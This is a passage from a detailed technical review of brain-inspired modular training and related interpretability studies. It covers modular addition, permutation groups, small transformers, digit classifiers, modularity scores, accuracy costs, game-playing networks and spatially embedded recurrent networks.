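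There is independent evidence that the contributions are imperfect. Zhong and colleagues studied a network that averages the positions of a and b on the circle, a method they call the Pizza algorithm. If a and b lie on nearly opposite sides, their average lies near the centre, where all directions are hard to tell apart. The contribution above is therefore multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. Using more circles helps because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

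Single neurons also add errors. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that each neuron contributes a useful wave, which peaks at the right answer, and two unwanted waves that depend on the neuron's phase, meaning how far its wave is shifted. In a network with 512 hidden neurons, the phases spread out evenly and the unwanted waves mostly cancel, but false peaks half as high as the true one remain at 2a and 2b. A BIMT network has far fewer active neurons, so the unwanted waves probably cancel less within each module.

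He et al. also call this process majority voting, but they mean that noise cancels out in a sum. Liu et al.'s description is acceptable if they mean the same thing, but "voting" still suggests that each module produces the whole answer and is occasionally wrong. The modules may instead produce different parts of the answer.

Addition modulo 91 shows how that could work. Since 91 = 7 × 13, one module could find the answer's remainder after division by 7 and another its remainder after division by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer can only be 10. Without the second module, 13 candidates are left, and a guess among them is right 7.7% of the time. Because 59 is prime, it can't be split like this, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency favours a group of candidates and the groups overlap at the right answer. As a rough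 comparison, the accuracies of 15%, 29% and 34% are about what guessing among seven, three and three remaining candidates would give. This is compatible with the addition of scores, because the network combines the groups by adding the cosines.

Removing a module can show that the rest of the network depends on it, but not how the modules combine. Running each module alone would be more informative, because if the modules literally vote, their average accuracy would have to be at least two thirds. Another test would be to double one module's output, which would change a sum but not a count of votes.

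The effect of removing a module is also hard to interpret if modules join before the last hidden layer. When one module is set to zero, the neurons where they join receive inputs unlike any in training, and this alone could lower accuracy. Modules may join this way here, since Liu and colleagues often saw three neurons in one layer connect to a single neuron in the next in other networks for the same task.

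### Reordering four objects

The 24 ways to reorder four objects form the permutation group S4. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering equivalent to applying one and then the other. Unlike in addition, the order of the two usually matters. With the same training as for modular addition, the network again reached 100% accuracy, and only nine embedding neurons remained active.

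Liu and colleagues think this number exactly matches a theory by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who had argued that networks solve such tasks with group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. It is faithful if no two elements have the same matrix. S4 has a faithful representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries each.

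The match between the nine neurons and the nine matrix entries is probably a coincidence. One of the neurons, neuron 22, gives the sign of a reordering, which is 1 if the reordering consists of an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise. The sign is a separate representation that uses single numbers, and no weighted sum of the nine matrix entries can reproduce it, so only eight neurons are left for the nine entries.

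Liu and colleagues also tested whether the learned embedding is a linear transformation of the faithful representation. They searched from 100 different starting points for the linear transformation that best turns the matrix entries into the embedding. Each time, the remaining squared error was 0.56 of the embedding's total squared size, where 0 would mean a perfect match, so the embedding is not a linear transformation of the faithful representation.

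Every active neuron except the sign neuron is zero for some reorderings and close to 1 or −1 for the rest. Liu and colleagues connect the nonzero values with subgroups and cosets. For example, the six reorderings that leave object 4 in last place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another of the six. The six that put object 4 in first place form a coset, a shifted copy of that subgroup.

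Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network mixes several representations because the mixture is sparser than any one of them. By their measure, the embedding has about 80 effective nonzero values out of 216, while three versions of the faithful representation have between 108 and 153. Since an L1 penalty favors sparsity, part of this pattern may come from BIMT rather than the task.

But cosets also appear in networks trained without BIMT. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer on reorderings of five and six objects in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values before the nonlinear function, and these values matched the cosets of some subgroup. Every network also had at least two sign neurons. In Stander and colleagues' explanation, a typical neuron is active only if a particular object is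 certainly not in a particular position, and the network combines many such facts to identify the result.

Stander and colleagues used exactly the same set-up as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda but arrived at a different explanation. The two explanations may overlap, because a neuron whose value depends only on where one object goes, and averages zero over all reorderings, is constant on cosets and also belongs to a single representation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that in a simplified two-layer network each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation, one that can't be broken down into smaller ones. But the neurons in their network square their inputs, and its training includes no penalty on connection length, so the theorem doesn't explain the sparse embedding in S4.

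The drawing helped by reducing the embedding to nine neurons, few enough to examine one by one. But it didn't show what algorithm the neurons carry out, and the most natural interpretation of the number nine turned out to be wrong.

### A small transformer

Liu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on in-context linear regression, where the network has to infer a rule from an example in its input. It receives x1, y1 and a new number x, where y1 = w × x1, and has to output w × x. Because w changes from case to case, the network must compute it each time as y1 divided by x1.

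The trained network was very sparse and predicted well. The drawing showed which neurons were active, but not where the network stored w, the most important quantity in the task. Liu and colleagues found that several active neurons in the residual stream were correlated with w, but no single neuron determined it, even under a strong penalty. Pairs of neurons were more informative. Neurons 8 and 9 together carry information about w, as do neurons 11 and 19, but in a nonlinear way.

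In this experiment, Liu and colleagues kept x1 away from zero because the division breaks down there. When they allowed values around zero, predictions were still good for large x1 but poor for small x1. A plot of neuron 9 against neuron 23 then showed four regions, with w changing abruptly at the borders. The network had apparently learned several local rules instead of one smooth rule.

### Handwritten digits

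For the digit images, nobody knows in advance what a good network should look like inside. Liu and colleagues saw the connections to the outer pixels disappear, which makes sense because those pixels are always blank. About 38 of the patterns in the first layer had large weights, and these were more complex than simple edges.

Most of the weights in the middle layer were negative, and most in the last layer were positive. Liu and colleagues suggest that the middle layer works by "pattern mismatching", so that the absence of a pattern counts as evidence for a digit. They don't know why this happens, or whether it would happen with other data or training methods.

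The outputs for 1 and 7 also moved next to each other, which the researchers think is probably because the digits look alike. This is weak evidence for that explanation, because any given pair would be neighbours one time in five if the ten digits stood in a row in random order, and other pairs, such as 3 and 8, look alike too.

In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) used activation patching to look for circuits in such a network. This method runs the network on two similar images, such as a 3 and an 8, and copies the activity of one neuron from the second run into the first. If the output shifts towards 8, the neuron helps distinguish the two digits. The neurons with the largest effects formed a small circuit that told 3 from 8 with 97.04% accuracy. Nainani interprets it as a circle detector, since an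 8 has closed loops and a 3 doesn't. But an 8 also has ink on the left where a 3 has none, and a circuit that detected only that ink would pass the same test. Nainani's second pair, 5 and 6, also differs by ink on the left.

Nainani also warns that making a network very sparse could force superposition on its few remaining neurons. He did not test whether this happens.

### Different drawings from almost the same start

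Liu and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the starting weights. They added random noise to one set of starting weights for modular addition and trained again. Even noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ changed the final graph. The modules mostly stayed in the same places, but the connections from the second layer to the output were quite different. Entirely different starting weights gave a wide variety of graphs, though all had a similar tree structure.

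Liu and colleagues conjecture that training has many branching points, where a small push leads to a different solution. The study of modular addition by He and colleagues describes one possible kind of branching point. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies, which grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out large and whose phases in the two layers already fit together. If two frequencies start out almost equal, a tiny change can determine which one dominates. A gap that grows exponentially only has to multiply by e about 14 times to go from 10⁻⁶ to 1. He and colleagues analysed ordinary training, and BIMT adds another source of sudden changes, because a neuron swap either happens or doesn't.

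In the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues name scale and this sensitivity as their two main concerns, and ask whether the changes are superficial or fundamental. For modular addition, the answer depends on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights can lead to different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues reply that the known algorithms are all versions of the same approximate scheme, with different frequencies and different ways of computing them. Mathematicians still can't predict the details. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how the representations that networks use for group tasks vary between random starts, and lists training networks for interpretability among its open problems.

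This sensitivity matters more for general claims than for understanding the particular network in the drawing. The three modules, the bow tie and the accuracies after removal all come from a single training run, and another run could give different results.

### Expected and unexpected findings

BIMT did best where Liu and colleagues knew what structure to look for. The networks trained on formulas split into parts as expected, and the circles for modular addition appeared without further analysis. These results show that BIMT can recover known structure in small networks, which was not guaranteed, since a penalty this strong could have destroyed or hidden it.

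The unexpected findings are less convincing. The drawing suggested voting, but the accuracies after removal contradict literal voting. The bow tie and the negative weights in the digit network have no agreed explanation. In S4, the number of neurons matched the theory, but the neurons themselves did not. Liu and colleagues could find that mismatch only because mathematicians had already worked out the representations of S4. For a task without such a theory, a reader might have accepted the first plausible interpretation.

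A blind test would be more informative. One group of researchers could train networks on tasks with and without hidden structure, and a second group could try to identify the structure from the drawings alone. The second group would also have to predict what changing a particular connection would do, because a description can fit a drawing and still be wrong about how the network works.

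## Controlled comparisons and the price in accuracy

Even if a network trained with BIMT is readable when drawn, an ordinary penalty on weights might have worked as well, or the network might have become simple by losing accuracy. To check, researchers have to train the same network in several ways and compare the results.

### Five ways to train one network

Liu and colleagues made this comparison on a small regression task. An MLP with two hidden layers receives x1 to x4 and must output x1x4 + x2x3 and x1x4 − x2x3. Both outputs need the same two products, so a tidy network would compute each product separately and combine them only at the end.

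| Training | Penalty in the loss | Swaps | Resulting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | No | No visible structure |
| L1 | Size of weights | No | Fairly sparse but not modular |
| L1 + local | Size times length | No | Reasonably readable, with some long connections |
| L1 + swap | Size of weights | Yes | Reasonably readable |
| BIMT | Size times length | Yes | Simplest, with two parallel modules |

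BIMT had a lower test loss than L1 alone but a higher one than training without a penalty. Liu and colleagues call the increase over unpenalized training "small" in the preprint and "moderate" in the journal version.

In the L1 + swap version, the program swaps neurons to shorten the connections, but the training penalty ignores length. The swaps therefore change neither the network's outputs nor its penalty, and they should have almost no effect on what it learns. (They may disturb training briefly, because the optimizer keeps running averages for each weight, which may not move with the neurons.) Training with L1 and rearranging the neurons once at the end should produce a similar diagram. Since the L1 + swap diagram was reasonably readable, the plain L1 network was hard to read partly because of the order of its neurons.

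Liu and colleagues also tested how far they could prune each network. They set all weights and biases smaller in magnitude than a threshold to zero, measured the test loss, and repeated this with other thresholds to get a curve of loss against the number of parameters left. BIMT and L1 + local had the best curves, both better than L1 alone. On this task, the length penalty made the network easier to compress, while adding swaps only made it easier to inspect visually.

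In Soligo and colleagues' game-playing networks, by contrast, the length penalty without swaps produced less sparsity than a plain penalty at equal reward. Swaps made up for this, especially when the penalty was strong. The timing of the penalty may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues apply it from the start, while Soligo and colleagues introduce it only after the network has learned to play, when some important connections are already long. Swaps can then shorten these connections, so the network can keep them at a smaller penalty and lose others.

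### A score for modularity

One reviewer of the journal version asked Liu and colleagues to define modularity, measure it (for example, with Newman's method), and repeat their runs from different random starts. They added scores averaged over five runs. Newman's score is the Q that Clune and colleagues used for their evolved networks.

To calculate it, a program divides the network into groups. *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* defines the score of a division as

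Q = sum over all groups of (e − a²)

where e is the share of all connections that run inside the group and a is the share of all connection ends that belong to it. If connections ignored the groups, both ends of a connection would fall in the same group with probability a². Q therefore measures how many more connections run inside groups than chance would produce. For weighted connections, the program can add up their sizes instead of counting them.

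The network for two distances, described at the beginning, has two separate modules with six connections each. For each module, e and a are both 1/2, so Q is 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. In general, k separate modules of equal size score 1 − 1/k, so two such modules score lower than three. According to the same paper, networks with strong groups typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

Liu and colleagues report the averages below. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the share of the rise from no penalty to BIMT that L1 alone achieved.

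| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Share of rise from L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: independence | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 82% |
| Formula: shared features | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 | 78% |
| Formula: composition | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | 74% |
| Two crescents | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 | None |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | 71% |
| Reordering four objects | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 | 48% |
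| Small transformer | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | None |
| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 16% |

BIMT has the highest average Q on every task. Q doesn't depend on the neurons' positions, so a tidier drawing can't explain this result. On the two crescents, however, the lead is only slightly larger than the spread between runs.

L1 accounts for most of the rise on the formulas and on modular addition. It does little or nothing for the transformer and the digit network, where almost all of the rise comes from the spatial part of BIMT. Even with BIMT, these two networks score below 0.3.

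The weak effect of L1 on digits has a parallel in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), which trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on images of digits and of clothing. The study pruned up to 90% of the weights and measured how much connection weight ran between groups of neurons. The trained networks were generally easier to divide into groups than networks with random starting weights, except when they were trained with both an L1 penalty and pruning.

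### Is it only sparsity?

A network with few connections tends to have a higher Q even if its connections are random. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* explains that a network can be divided into groups in so many ways that some divisions will, by chance, have few connections between groups. A search for the best division finds these. *When are networks truly modular?* shows that the effect grows as the network becomes sparser, and argues that only scores above those of comparable random networks are evidence of real groups.

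Liu and colleagues' table has no such comparison. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compares each trained network with random networks that have the same sparsity and distribution of weights. Small, pruned image networks were often more modular than about 99.7% of their random counterparts. Networks trained on random data, which did not become more accurate, were much less modular. So trained networks can have real groups, but the table doesn't show how much of BIMT's lead over L1 would remain in this comparison.

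Another difficulty is that setting A to zero, which is how Liu and colleagues describe plain L1, also weakens the penalty. Two random positions in a row of length 1 are 1/3 apart on average, so with A = 2 and y* = 0.1, the settings used for the formulas, the average connection has length 0.77. With A = 0 it has length 0.1. At the same λ, BIMT would penalize an average connection almost eight times as heavily as L1 does. With y* = 0.5, the setting used for the other large tasks, the ratio is still more than two. A stronger L1 penalty might therefore have narrowed the gap in modularity.

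Soligo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by varying λ for each method and comparing networks that performed equally well. They used values of λ ten times smaller for the networks without length weighting, so that both groups covered a similar range of rewards. The benefits they found from length weighting, better isolation and a better match with activity, therefore hold at equal reward. They think the advantage in isolation shrinks under a strong penalty because strong sparsity forces the network into isolated pathways whether or not they are short.

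In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues also found that BIMT gave recurrent networks a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than L1 did.

Sparsity can still promote modularity when neurons have no positions. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) examines such networks as they learn several tasks under L1 penalties of different strengths, with 30 runs at each strength. Its measure of modularity gives more weight to connections that strongly affect the output, so it reflects functional modularity more closely than a count of connections does.

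Q is also poorly suited to layered networks. It compares the network with one in which any two neurons may connect, but in an MLP only neurons in neighbouring layers can. A module that runs through several layers therefore has few connections for its size, and Soligo and colleagues found that the standard search split such modules. It also grouped inputs with the many neurons they feed, although these neurons belonged to different modules. A network left whole always scores zero, since e and a are both 1, so the search will prefer any split that scores above zero, even if the network does a single job.

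Soligo and colleagues changed the search to deal with this. After the usual division, their program merges neighbouring groups as long as merging raises the sum of two scores, one for how isolated the groups are and one for how well they match correlated activity. Across all penalty strengths, merging raised the isolation score by 16.8% and the match score by 33.7%. These gains are partly due to the program optimizing the same two scores, so tests of what the groups do are better evidence.

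### How much accuracy BIMT costs

Liu and colleagues also compare performance, again over five runs. The table gives the average squared error for the formulas and the transformer, and the share of wrong answers for the digits.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | BIMT relative to no penalty | Same ratio in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula: independence | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
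| Formula: shared features | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Formula: composition | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Small transformer | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

On the other three tasks, all the networks were 100% accurate.

In the preprint, the digit network's accuracy falls from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more errors. In the journal version it falls only to 98.2%. That drop is about as large as the spread between runs, so the true loss of accuracy on digits may be close to zero.

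Liu and colleagues summarize these results as "no or a modest performance drop". Whether this is fair for the formulas depends on what the network is for. Because the loss is a squared error, a loss 10.8 times as high means a typical error only 3.3 times as large. For the composition formula, the typical error rises from about 0.011 to 0.036, while the correct answers average about 1. That is accurate enough for someone who wants to discover the formula. Once they see that the network adds two squares and takes the square root, they can write down the exact formula and no longer need the network.

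The drop in accuracy is harder to call "modest" if the network itself will be used to make predictions. An error three times as large can make the network useless to someone who needs precision, and the transformer's loss more than doubled on a task with a one-line answer.

The three perfect accuracy scores are weak evidence of how much BIMT reduces performance. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks highest, so a network can become much less certain without losing any accuracy. A reviewer called BIMT's usefulness "questionable" because it reduces performance. In their reply, Liu and colleagues point out that "hard" and "soft" measures may behave differently, and say they can't tell whether sparsity or modularity causes the loss.

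The comparison with L1 doesn't settle this either. BIMT had a lower loss than L1 on the regression task with two products, but in the table its loss is about seven times that of L1 on two of the formulas and 2.5 times on the transformer. The difference in penalty strength could explain much of these higher losses. On the shared-features formula, L1 raised the loss by only 9%, as expected from a weak penalty.

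Part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from shrunken weights rather than modularity. The transformer and the digit network finish training with the penalty at its strongest, which shrinks even the useful weights below their best values. In Soligo and colleagues' networks, the final training without the penalty improved performance without making the modules less isolated. The same step might lower the losses in the table, but Liu and colleagues did not include it.

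### Finding circuits automatically

A drawing stops being useful once a network is too large to inspect by eye, so it matters whether BIMT also helps a program that searches for circuits. Nainani tested this on digit networks trained in the same five ways. His program uses activation patching. It copies one neuron's activity at a time from the run on one image, such as an 8, into the run on a similar image, such as a 3, then measures how close the output scores, called logits, come to those of the first run. It averages the results over many images and keeps the neurons in each layer that bring the logits closest.

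Nainani then measured the difference between the circuit's logits and the whole network's. A smaller difference means a more faithful circuit. The circle task uses pairs such as 3 and 8, and the straight-line task uses pairs such as 9 and 4.

| Training | Circles: logit difference | Circles: sparsity | Circles: seconds | Lines: logit difference | Lines: sparsity | Lines: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
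| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 0.986 | 93.8 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 0.984 | 84.5 |
| L1 + local | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 0.982 | 94.3 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 0.981 | 86.5 |
| L1 + swap | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 0.963 | 94.8 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 0.958 | 86.9 |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 0.955 | 94.3 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 0.956 | 86.1 |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 0.864 | 95.4 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 0.864 | 86.5 |

Nainani concludes that BIMT "outperforms" the other methods on all three measures. On the circle task, it clearly has the smallest logit difference. On the line task, its lead over L1 is 0.05, far less than the margins of error. The line task may not be about lines, since a 9 has a closed loop and many handwritten 4s don't.

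The margins of error are also too narrow, because they leave out how much the result would change if Nainani trained the networks again. He evaluated each network 50 times on random samples of 500 images, so the margins reflect only the choice of images. Liu and colleagues had found that tiny changes in the starting weights can change the final network.

Comparing L1 with L1 + swap gives a rough idea of this missing variation. Swaps should hardly affect what a network learns under a plain L1 penalty, so the two networks should score about the same. But L1 + swap does better by 0.39 on circles and worse by 0.31 on lines, so differences of this size may be due to chance. BIMT's lead of 1.07 over L1 on circles is much larger than that, but its lead of 0.52 over L1 + local is only slightly larger.

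Logit differences also depend on the scale of the logits. A penalty that shrinks the weights tends to shrink the outputs, which makes the differences smaller even if the circuit is no more faithful. This could explain part of the large gap between the dense network and the rest. On the pair 3 and 8, BIMT's circuit was 97.04% accurate and L1's was 96.08%, so their accuracies were much closer than their logit differences of 1.27 and 2.34.

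The results on sparsity are more convincing. BIMT's circuit for circles has 1.4% of the possible connections and L1's has 4.5%, so a person would have about a third as many to examine with BIMT. L1 + local, at 1.8%, does almost as well as BIMT, as it did in the pruning test. The circuits are sparse mainly because the networks were already sparse.

Nainani also hoped that modular networks would narrow the search for circuits. The search was only 0.6% faster on circles and 1.8% faster on lines in networks trained with BIMT than in those trained with L1. Such small gains are not surprising, because the program tests every neuron, including those with almost no connections. Skipping the inactive neurons might save much more time.

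None of these measures would detect superposition, Nainani's main worry about very sparse networks. A circuit whose neurons each have several unrelated meanings could be small, faithful and well separated from the rest of the network, and a reader would still misunderstand it.

### Memory and training time

Nainani also measured how much memory and time training took. He expected storing the coordinates to increase memory use and calculating the distances to slow training, but found that the swaps were mainly responsible for both. Networks with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much GPU memory and took much longer to train.

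By contrast, the penalty caused most of the 17% increase in training time for Soligo and colleagues, even though they swapped neurons far more often than Nainani did. Their layers were small, which makes the search short, and the two projects used different software. The extra memory probably also depends on the software, because a trial swap involves the weights of only two neurons at a time. We therefore can't infer much from either result about how much time and memory the method would add for a large model.

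Nainani lists slower inference as another drawback. The network trained with BIMT took 65.77 seconds to process 500,000 images, and the one trained with L1 took 64.65. But the two networks have the same number of neurons and do the same arithmetic, so the 1.7% difference is probably measurement noise. The finished network can be far smaller if users delete the unused weights. In Soligo and colleagues' three games, the networks ended up with 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than ordinary ones.

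### Modules in game-playing networks

Soligo and colleagues ran the most thorough independent test so far. In one of their grid games, the player must reach the correct one of two keys. The game with moving obstacles has a flat and a three-dimensional version. The average reward is the share of games won.

At the penalty strength where modules appeared, the reward fell by 0.8% in the key game, 11.4% in the flat obstacle game and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one. The drop was larger in the obstacle games because a strong penalty makes the networks neglect the obstacles. Losing more than a tenth of the reward is a lot for such simple games, and Soligo and colleagues call the trade-off a barrier to adoption.

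In return, Soligo and colleagues got modules that each handled movement along one axis, such as left and right. To check this, they disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50, and let the network play 10,000 games. In one key-game network, disabling the up-and-down module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, it reduced them by 91%, but disabling the left-and-right module reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

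In the obstacle games, players with a disabled module won less often, but the share of their moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules evidently still produced sensible moves. This is better evidence of separate functions than the results from Liu and colleagues' modular addition network, where removing any module made accuracy collapse.

Soligo and colleagues also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module, so that it acted wrongly instead of not at all. In the key game, up-and-down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. Disabling the module lowered the ratio to 9 to 1, and reversing the signs led to 103 failures for every success. The module therefore determines the direction of these moves as well as how often the player makes them.

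Soligo and colleagues used a drawing of a network trained to play the video game Pong to find a fault in it. The player's paddle moves along only one axis, so the network formed a single module, and at moderate penalty strengths it still won every point with as few as 37 parameters. The drawing showed strong connections from the opponent's position. In this version of the game the opponent follows the ball, so its position indicates roughly where the ball is, but a player that relies on it may fail against an opponent with a different strategy. When they removed this input and retrained the network, it performed only slightly worse. Other researchers had already found the same fault by another method, so the example confirms that such a drawing can expose a real weakness, though in a network small enough to inspect by hand.

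## Recurrent networks and the comparison with brains

In an MLP, signals travel one way, from input to output. In a brain they also travel in loops, and a recurrent neural network (RNN) imitates this. It works in time steps. At each step, every hidden neuron receives the current input and also the activity of all the hidden neurons, including itself, from the step before:

new activity = φ(W × old activity + W_in × input + b)

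Here W holds the weights between hidden neurons, W_in holds the weights from the input, b holds the constants, and φ is the fixed nonlinear function. Another set of weights turns the hidden activity into an output. The loops let the network retain information about earlier inputs.

The neurons of an RNN trained on many tasks often fall into functional groups. RNNs have the same permutation symmetry as MLPs, so ordinary training does nothing to place the members of a group near one another, whereas in brains they often lie close together. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues asked whether BIMT would make neurons with similar functions cluster together.

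### Twenty tasks on a grid

They placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 by 20 grid and trained the network on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The input has two rings of 16 neurons, each ring encoding a direction, plus 20 signals that identify the task and one that indicates when to respond. In some tasks the network has to respond with the input direction or its opposite. Other tasks require it to remember a direction during a delay or compare two stimuli. The tasks share some parts, so groups of neurons could specialize in these parts.

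All weights have the plain L1 penalty, and connections between hidden neurons have an extra penalty for length. With A = 1, the penalty per unit of weight is 1 + d, where d is the city-block distance on a grid with sides of length 1. A connection between opposite corners is then 2.9 times as expensive as a neuron's connection to itself. In the MLPs for formulas the range was a factor of 21, so the pressure here is mild. (The printed formula divides distances by 400 instead of 20, but then no connection could be longer than 0.1, and Liu and colleagues describe some that are about 0.6 long.)

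After training, about 100 neurons were still important, and they lay in the middle of the grid. To group them by function, Liu and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied between the trials of each task. This gave each neuron a profile of 20 numbers, and neurons with similar profiles formed a cluster. The clusters appeared as patches on the grid. Most of the strong connections were short, with a second peak at a length of about 0.6, probably from connections between patches.

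To test the patches, Liu and colleagues measured the share of neurons with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours, and how far the clusters spread on average. They compared the results with those from 10,000 random shuffles of the important neurons among their positions. The BIMT network scored well below its shuffled versions on both measures, while networks trained with L1 or without a penalty looked no different from theirs.

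The shuffles only exchange important neurons with one another, so the crowding in the middle can't explain the result for BIMT. The results for the other two networks were certain in advance, because nothing in their training depends on position and their layout is already a random shuffle. A more informative comparison would be to train a network with L1, swap its neurons afterwards to shorten the wire, and then apply the same two measures. If that network did as well, the patches would come from the rearrangement and not from anything special in what the network learned. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

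### Clusters without connections

Another problem is that the tasks don't require hidden neurons to communicate at all. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) trained networks in which each hidden neuron connects only to itself. These networks learned the 20 tasks faster than a fully connected RNN and ended up equally accurate.

If a linear neuron has a self-connection of weight w and receives a constant input b, its activity settles at b/(1 − w). When w is near 0, the neuron follows its current input and retains almost nothing from earlier ones. When w = 1, its activity never settles but adds up everything it receives, so it acts as a memory. The trained self-connection weights fell into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1. Removing the neurons with weights near 0 made no difference, while removing those with weights near 1 reduced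 performance to chance on every task except two that need no memory. Khona and colleagues also found that adding the task signal to the stimulus signals was enough to produce the right answers.

Even so, these unconnected neurons fell into 12 functional clusters by the same measure that Liu and colleagues later used. The clusters came from the input weights, because tasks with common parts had similar weights for the signals that identify each task. Neurons can therefore be in the same cluster because they receive similar inputs, even if they don't work together.

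The patches in the BIMT network still show that the network kept some connections between different hidden neurons. The penalty ignores the length of input and output connections, and a self-connection has length zero wherever the neuron lies, so only connections between different hidden neurons can pull those neurons together. But we can't conclude that the network needed those connections to do the tasks.

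Khona and colleagues built a harder set of 84 tasks to address this problem. It keeps the original 20 and adds 24 in which the right answer shifts with the length of the delay and 40 in which the answer has to keep moving around the ring. Networks of unconnected neurons never got above 50% accuracy, even with about six times as many neurons as the original tasks needed. Liu and colleagues also trained a BIMT network on this set, with its neurons in a single row, and again found that functional clusters were more compact than in shuffled versions. This is better evidence than the result on the original 20 tasks, because the network needs connections between its neurons to do the harder set.

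### What the layout costs

Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with L1 at many penalty strengths. For each method, they looked at the Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both error and sparsity.

| Tasks | Layout | BIMT's frontier compared with L1's |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Grid | Better |
| 20 | Row | About the same |
| 84 | Row | About the same |

On the grid, BIMT networks were sparser than L1 networks in both active neurons and wire length. The wire-length comparison partly favors BIMT by design, because the L1 networks never had their neurons rearranged. The comparison of active neurons is fairer.

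BIMT did no worse than L1 at equal sparsity in any of the three cases, so anyone who would have used an L1 penalty anyway could get the spatial order without losing performance. This is a better result than on the formulas, although Liu and colleagues did not compare networks of equal sparsity there. However, the "superior performance" in their abstract holds only for the easy tasks on the grid. Changing the layout alone removed the advantage, so we can't tell whether the harder tasks would also remove it on a grid.

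The row may do worse because each neuron has fewer close neighbours. A neuron in a row has 10 others within five steps, while a neuron on a grid has 60. A group of 30 neurons that work together fits into a small patch of the grid but has to stretch out along a row, so the penalty falls on long connections that the network needs.

Khona and colleagues have other evidence that keeping wiring short reduces performance only a little. Before training, they removed every connection longer than a fixed distance from RNNs on a 50 by 50 grid, then trained the remaining connections without a length penalty. The table shows results on the 84 tasks after 10,000 training steps.

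| Network | Accuracy | Connections between hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Local, up to distance 10 | 81.5% | 792,000 |
| Local, up to distance 6 | 79.9% | 282,000 |
| Full, 2,500 neurons | 71% | 6,250,000 |
| Full, 676 neurons | 69% | 457,000 |
| L1, 2,500 neurons, best strength | 73% | 687,000 |

The local networks learned faster than all the others. But networks with equally few connections chosen at random did almost as well, so most of the gain came from having few connections rather than short ones. Position seems to neither help nor hurt accuracy much.

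### Adding a cost on communication

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues at Cambridge published a similar method in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023). They wanted to explain why brains look as they do, and readability was not their aim. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, a follow-up from the same group, describe the design. The network has 100 hidden neurons in a box of 5 × 5 × 4 positions, and the penalty on each connection is

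|weight| × distance × communicability

Communicability measures how easily a signal can get from one neuron to another by any route. Connection strengths are first scaled so that unusually strong ones don't dominate. Direct connections then count fully, two-step routes count half, three-step routes a sixth, and so on. The penalty on a long connection is therefore largest when many other routes already link the two neurons.

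The task is a small maze-navigation problem. The network receives the goal's position, one corner of a 3 × 3 grid, as input for 20 time steps. After 10 more steps without that input, it must select whichever of two moves leads closer to the goal.

Unlike BIMT, this method has no swaps, so every neuron keeps its position. The neurons can still organize themselves because each one receives all the inputs and feeds all the outputs, which makes any position in the box equally good for a given job. BIMT also adds a fixed penalty for every connection, however short, while this method doesn't penalize self-connections. BIMT has no term for communication, so its penalty on a long connection doesn't depend on whether that connection duplicates other routes or provides the only one.

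According to the University of Cambridge, the networks developed hubs, highly connected neurons that pass information across the network. They also used much less wiring than a typical AI system, as expected when training penalizes it. More surprisingly, individual neurons came to represent a mixture of things, such as several locations in the maze, instead of one each.

The spatial networks were also more modular than L1 networks. Sheeran and colleagues found the same in networks that communicate by pulses and recognize spoken digits, so the result doesn't depend on one task. L1 networks became modular too, but the spatial networks concentrated more of their weight on a few connections. Networks with only the distance term concentrated it most, so this effect doesn't need the communication term.

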